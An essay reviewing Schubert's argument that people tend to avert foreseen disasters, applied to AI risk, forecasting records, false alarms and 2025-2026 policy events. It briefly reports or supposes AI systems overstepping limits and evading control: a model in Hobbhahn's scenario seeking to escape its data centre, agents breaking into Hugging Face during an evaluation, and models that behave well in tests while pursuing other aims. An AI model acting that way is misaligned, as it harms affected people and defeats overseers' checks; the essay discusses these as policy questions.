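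That prediction was made in advance, but this list too consists of selected examples. The same post reports that superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths, so the most skilled forecasters didn't make the mistake. A commenter pointed out that people who isolated protected themselves as well as others. People may do much less about a danger when they can't protect themselves by acting alone.

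Scored forecasts come closer to a fair sample. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts on dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The organisers analysed these in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

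Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. This doesn't show that the forecasts were too high, because unlikely events usually don't occur even when their probability is judged correctly. On two questions about responses to climate change, the participants were too hopeful, which is the opposite of sleepwalk bias. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

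Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Schubert blames excessive pessimism on extending current trends, but over three years that method worked as well as expert judgement. This is only weak evidence against him, since few of the questions involved a visible disaster that people were rushing to prevent. Accuracy on the short-term questions was also not associated with any particular view of long-term risk, so the scores can't settle whether the pessimists or the optimists about extinction are right.

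### Do false alarms cost warners their credibility?

If people usually avert the disasters they see coming, those who warn of them will often look wrong. Some people who worry about AI fear that if they warn of extinction and a decade passes without a catastrophe, the public will stop listening. In a comment on the EA Forum, Schubert guessed that this "cry wolf" effect will be smaller than they think. He expects people to look more at how powerful AI systems seem at the time than at whether anyone has warned about them before.

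Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, studied residents of the southeastern United States, where tornado warnings are common. Neither the number of warnings in a county nor the share that were false predicted whether people took protective action. People's beliefs about the share of false alarms didn't match the real share, which may be why the real share had so little effect. But the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) cites evidence that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at getting people to prepare.

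Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a controlled experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which false alarms moderately reduced participants' trust and compliance. Both improved when the forecast included a probability. This supports Schubert's guess that false alarms have a limited effect, but not his reason for it. People learn within hours whether a tornado warning was right, but they can watch AI grow more capable for years without learning whether the warnings about it were correct.

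The fear of raising a false alarm can do harm even if the public is forgiving. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (*Crying wolf*, 2024) found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but very large dangers because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one study, participants who imagined being experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a deadly new virus were less willing to warn under their own names than anonymously (4.56 against 5.25 on a seven-point scale). The fear has some basis, as even judges and lawyers thought a warning was less justified when the danger did not appear. But participants blamed someone less for a false alarm if that person had said how unlikely the danger was.

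That finding is in tension with Schubert's suggestion that an alarming prediction moves people more than a warning. A speaker who presents a 50 per cent warning as a prediction may get more action this time but be trusted less afterwards. Yet even scrupulous warners will look wrong most of the time. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out that warnings are usually about very bad events, and so are worth giving while the probability is still low. Of twenty justified warnings about separate 5 per cent risks, about nineteen will come to nothing. Successful prevention adds to the apparent false alarms, because the public can't easily tell an averted disaster from one that was never going to happen.

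## Will governments and the public respond to AI in time?

In *The next decades might be wild* (2022), the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn presents a scenario of how AI might develop. In it, someone uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another model tries to found a cult that will free it from its data centre, and a medical AI hacks a large cluster of computers. The public forgets each incident as quickly as "an oil spill in the 2010s or a crypto scam in 2022".

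Schubert commented that he found this implausible. An oil spill upsets people, but they understand it, and it doesn't normally make them expect many more. The harm in Hobbhahn's scenario comes from a new and poorly understood technology that grows much more powerful every year, so Schubert expected far more alarm.

However, alarm might not be enough. In Hobbhahn's scenario, governments pass laws on AI, but politicians fill them with unrelated causes, and companies soon find ways around the rules on human oversight.

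### Why Schubert expects governments to step in

In *Crises reveal centralisation* (2023), Schubert argues that two common assumptions make power look more widely spread than it is. "Extrapolation from normalcy" is the assumption that an actor's apparent power in fairly normal times is a good guide to its power in general. "Naive behaviourism about power" is the assumption that an actor's power corresponds directly to its official and easily observable actions. Someone who makes both assumptions will conclude that technology companies are powerful relative to governments, because the companies usually pursue huge projects with little interference.

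Schubert thinks governments leave companies alone largely because of liberal ideology, which they set aside when they feel threatened. During the Second World War, many governments took control of much of the economy, and during Covid-19 they drastically restricted businesses and personal freedom. Powerful countries have also limited the spread of nuclear weapons, though they haven't stopped it. Even in quiet times, weaker actors often hold back because they foresee how stronger ones would react, and an observer who counts only official decisions will miss this influence.

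Sleepwalk bias encourages both assumptions. People who think of others as short-sighted won't expect a company to hold back for fear of the government, or a government to act when its security is at stake. Schubert expects the opposite with AI. He thinks the US government "wouldn't sit idly by" if it came to see AI progress as a security threat, whether by an American company or a foreign actor.

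He adds that such a moment may never come, partly because companies can also foresee an intervention. They may try to prevent it by keeping in close contact with officials or by reducing the threat officials perceive. A company could do the latter by making its systems safer, or by only making them look safer. The historical examples show that governments can act forcefully, but not that they will act early or well.

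On the EA Forum, Schubert has asked for more detailed work on how governments might get involved in AI. He thought it a good question whether they would rely on regulation and treaties or nationalise the industry. He also disagreed with advice that effective altruists should assume nobody else will act when something is missing, because in many cases well-placed people have done so.

### Barnett's forecast about deceptive AI

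In late 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett quoted Schubert's reply to Hobbhahn and argued that events had strengthened it. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, and leading AI scientists had signed a statement on the risk of extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless. Based on the timing, Barnett thought the main cause of this response was impressive new language models rather than a push by effective altruists. If so, more capable models should bring a stronger response whether or not anyone campaigns for it.

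Barnett applied the argument to a harder problem, AI that behaves well in tests while pursuing other aims. Some safety researchers expect regulators to accept superficial tests for this. Barnett disagreed, because people often listen to experts, AI improves gradually enough for researchers to demonstrate its failures, and people naturally care about not being killed by AI. He estimated a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulation, question it after altering its weights, or check its answers with a second model that acts as a lie detector.

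He did not predict that these methods would catch every deception. He also expected legislators to make mistakes, and cited a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even when they infringed no copyright. He therefore urged effective altruists to work on the quality of AI regulation, since some regulation was likely anyway. This advice is risky if regulation was not likely, because the people most worried about AI would have stopped pressing for rules that nobody else would demand.

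### The case that the response will come too late or do too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2017 that there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities that match or exceed those of humans. A fire alarm warns people of a fire, but it also makes clear that everyone else has heard the warning, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks no event will do this for AGI. Some leading scientists had written that they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it with their current tools, once their own work stopped feeling difficult, or once AI impressed them in ways that still felt magical. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who waits for such signs will still be waiting when AGI is about to arrive.

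Barnett read this as part of a wider view that AI would have few visible effects until it took over. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had described a small team in a basement building an AI that would then rewrite itself and rapidly become far more intelligent. That picture looks less plausible now that large companies have developed AI over many years in full public view. But the fire alarm argument doesn't depend on it, because people can watch AI become more powerful and still disagree about when to act.

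Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares raise another problem in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Policymakers they meet in Washington often think the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry think regulation will fix the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally. This is close to Schubert's reasoning. If each group relaxes because it trusts the other to respond, the optimistic prediction is self-defeating. As of August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares saw nothing approaching a serious response from governments.

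Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, makes a case for doom that requires much less pessimism about society. He had published ten reasons for expecting AGI to end in ruin. Schubert pointed out on Twitter that nine concerned the nature of AI and only one society's response, so he thought the list worked better as a warning than as a prediction. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of effective altruism, likewise thought that MIRI's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science, and that MIRI's confidence put people off because sociology is so hard to predict.

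Bensinger replied in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023). Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Deployment, as he uses the word, is the problem of using powerful AI safely while keeping others from causing a catastrophe with it. If both are as difficult as he believes, he needs to assume very little about society. He assumes, for example, that if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would, and that humanity doesn't consistently match its efforts to a problem's difficulty. He granted that people might panic and ban many kinds of AI, which might delay superintelligence by 5 or even 20 years. But if it arrived in 2055 instead of 2035, he would still expect catastrophe.

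Schubert answered that doom depends on society's response, which is uncertain, so doom is uncertain too and its probability can't be very high. Bensinger agreed that the uncertainty about society's response was one of his main reasons for hope. How much this uncertainty should lower the estimate depends on how effective a response would be. In the formula from the previous section, suppose the risk without a response is 90 per cent. If a serious response would remove three-quarters of that, the risk could be anywhere from 22.5 to 90 per cent, depending on how likely people are to respond. If it would remove only a tenth, the range is 81 to 90 per cent, so uncertainty about whether society will respond hardly changes the estimate.

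Moskovitz had a good reply to the distinction itself. He counted the deployment problem as part of society's response, because competition between companies, regulation and safety norms all affect deployment. Bensinger accepted that claims about society matter there, but maintained that he needed only weak ones. He also argued that a society able to handle large and unusual dangers would start too early and leave itself a wide margin, so if ours were such a society, we should already be able to see it doing this.

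The two sides therefore disagree about whether people will see the danger early, whether governments and companies can act together, and whether their actions will remove much of the risk. Events in 2025 and 2026 bear on all three questions.

### Do people see the danger early?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The aftermath is a partial test of Schubert's disagreement with Hobbhahn, although the incident was much milder than a deadly virus. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) covered new technical reports on the incident in September, but one would expect that of a specialist newsletter. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building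 AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Hobbhahn's characters would have forgotten the incident by then. Still, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 also led to years of litigation, so a lawsuit doesn't establish that people fear AI in the way Schubert expected.

Candidates who back AI regulation did well in the midterm elections of November 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, found in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI safety campaign groups did well and industry groups did poorly. But it judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), describes candidates campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters who want AI regulated for those reasons may not support costly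 measures against extinction.

Public attention to AI risk has also risen and fallen. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described how people had moved on from their early alarm and begun using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. By September, according to the Center for AI Safety, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had renewed public attention to the risk.

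Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, some of them senior, signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. Their signatures count against the idea that fear of looking foolish will keep insiders quiet. The statement isn't a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, though, because people still don't generally agree that it is time to stop.

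### Can governments and companies act together?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to tell Anthropic to block foreign access to its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily (2026). This was close to a direct test of Schubert's forecast, made three years earlier, that the US government would intervene in this way against an American company. By 6 July, the Center for AI Safety was reporting that the restrictions on Fable 5 had ended. The episode is good evidence that the government has this power and will use it, but much weaker evidence that it would keep a restriction in place for years.

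In October, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House, which fits Schubert's expectation that companies will keep talking to the government. The United States and China had begun their own talks by late September. Yudkowsky had doubted that the two countries would cooperate "deeply" on AI before it caused a disaster, and talks alone don't prove him wrong.

American policy on AI has been inconsistent. AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026) recounts how President Trump overturned Biden's executive order, which was Barnett's leading example of a serious response. Juhyun Nam's opinion piece *An AI threat looms, and we are not prepared* criticises the Trump administration for urging Congress to override state AI safety laws. But Trump has also signed his own AI order, with a 30-day review period. Shakeel Hashim, who writes for Transformer, considers that order inevitable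 because he thinks opposition to all AI regulation was always doomed.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Before the midterms, Hashim expected the most promising bill to fail (*The best AI bill yet may not get far*). House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the election, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. The Democrats then won both houses. Transformer now considers strong legislation much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature.

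Britain has a similar gap between concern and action. In an opinion piece for The Spectator Australia, the campaign group ControlAI says more than a hundred British parliamentarians have backed its statement on extinction risk, but complains that the prime minister's office has not yet caught up with them.

### Does the response remove much of the risk?

American states have gone further than Congress. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article by The Paypers, describes the main laws. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, which will also require annual independent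 audits from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster says Illinois is the first state to require such audits.

These laws would have surprised anyone who expected humanity to ignore AI, but they mostly make companies disclose what they do. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. The laws also don't prescribe the kinds of tests for deception that Barnett had in mind, so his forecast is still unresolved.

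A voluntary delay by one AI company can be a real sacrifice and still achieve little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

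The estimate comes from a model and covers only timing, so it leaves out any safety gains Anthropic makes during those weeks. A delay that applied to every developer could also achieve much more. Even so, the estimate supports Bensinger's view that people can respond and still leave most of the danger in place. Schubert has a stronger case that governments and the public will react than that their reaction will be enough.

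### One large threat or several?

Schubert also thinks those who warn of existential risk too often give similar attention to several unrelated threats, which makes the threats seem about equally large. For instance, Toby Ord discussed climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI in a talk on how the risks had changed since he wrote *The Precipice*.

Schubert asks readers to compare two people's beliefs about existential risk over the next 50 years. Alice sees a single threat, with a risk of 20 per cent. Bob sees four independent threats, with risks of 6, 6, 5 and 5 per cent. Bob's view is "disjunctive", because any one of the threats would be enough to cause a catastrophe. On his estimates, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 80 per cent, so he also puts the total risk at about 20 per cent.

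Schubert suspects many people would find Bob more reasonable, because Alice seems fixated on one danger while Bob seems balanced and modest. He finds Alice more credible. Serious existential threats are rare, and it is debatable whether humanity faces even one yet, so evidence of four at once would be surprising. He also thinks the distribution of risks may be heavy-tailed, meaning that most threats are tiny and a few are very large. If so, one big risk is still unlikely, but much more likely than four moderate ones.

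Some invented figures show how large the difference could be. Suppose there are four possible threats, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of posing a risk of at least 5 per cent and a 1 in 40 chance of posing a risk of at least 20 per cent. If the threats are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 20 per cent is about 1 in 10, while the chance that all four reach 5 per cent is 1 in 10,000.

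*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who slightly overestimates each of many risks will get a total that is far too high, even though each figure looks moderate. If Bob's four risks were really 3 per cent each, the total would be 11 per cent instead of 20.

Schubert recommends emphasising AI, and possibly synthetic biology, over existential risk in general. Ord's estimates fit this advice better than the outline of his talk does. He puts the risk from AI this century at about one in ten, more than half of his total of one in six.

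The best objection is that threats aren't independent, and that their number depends on how one divides them. Fast technological progress could make several dangers serious at once, and then four moderate risks would be less of a coincidence. AI could itself be the common cause. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists AI that destabilises nuclear strategy as a danger separate from AI that seizes control, and quotes Ord's remark that experts disagree about which AI threat is the greatest. Alice's single threat might therefore be Bob's four under one name. Schubert could still be right that campaigners should talk mainly about AI, but they would need to say which danger they mean, because a test that catches a deceptive model won't stop someone from using an obedient one to design a virus.
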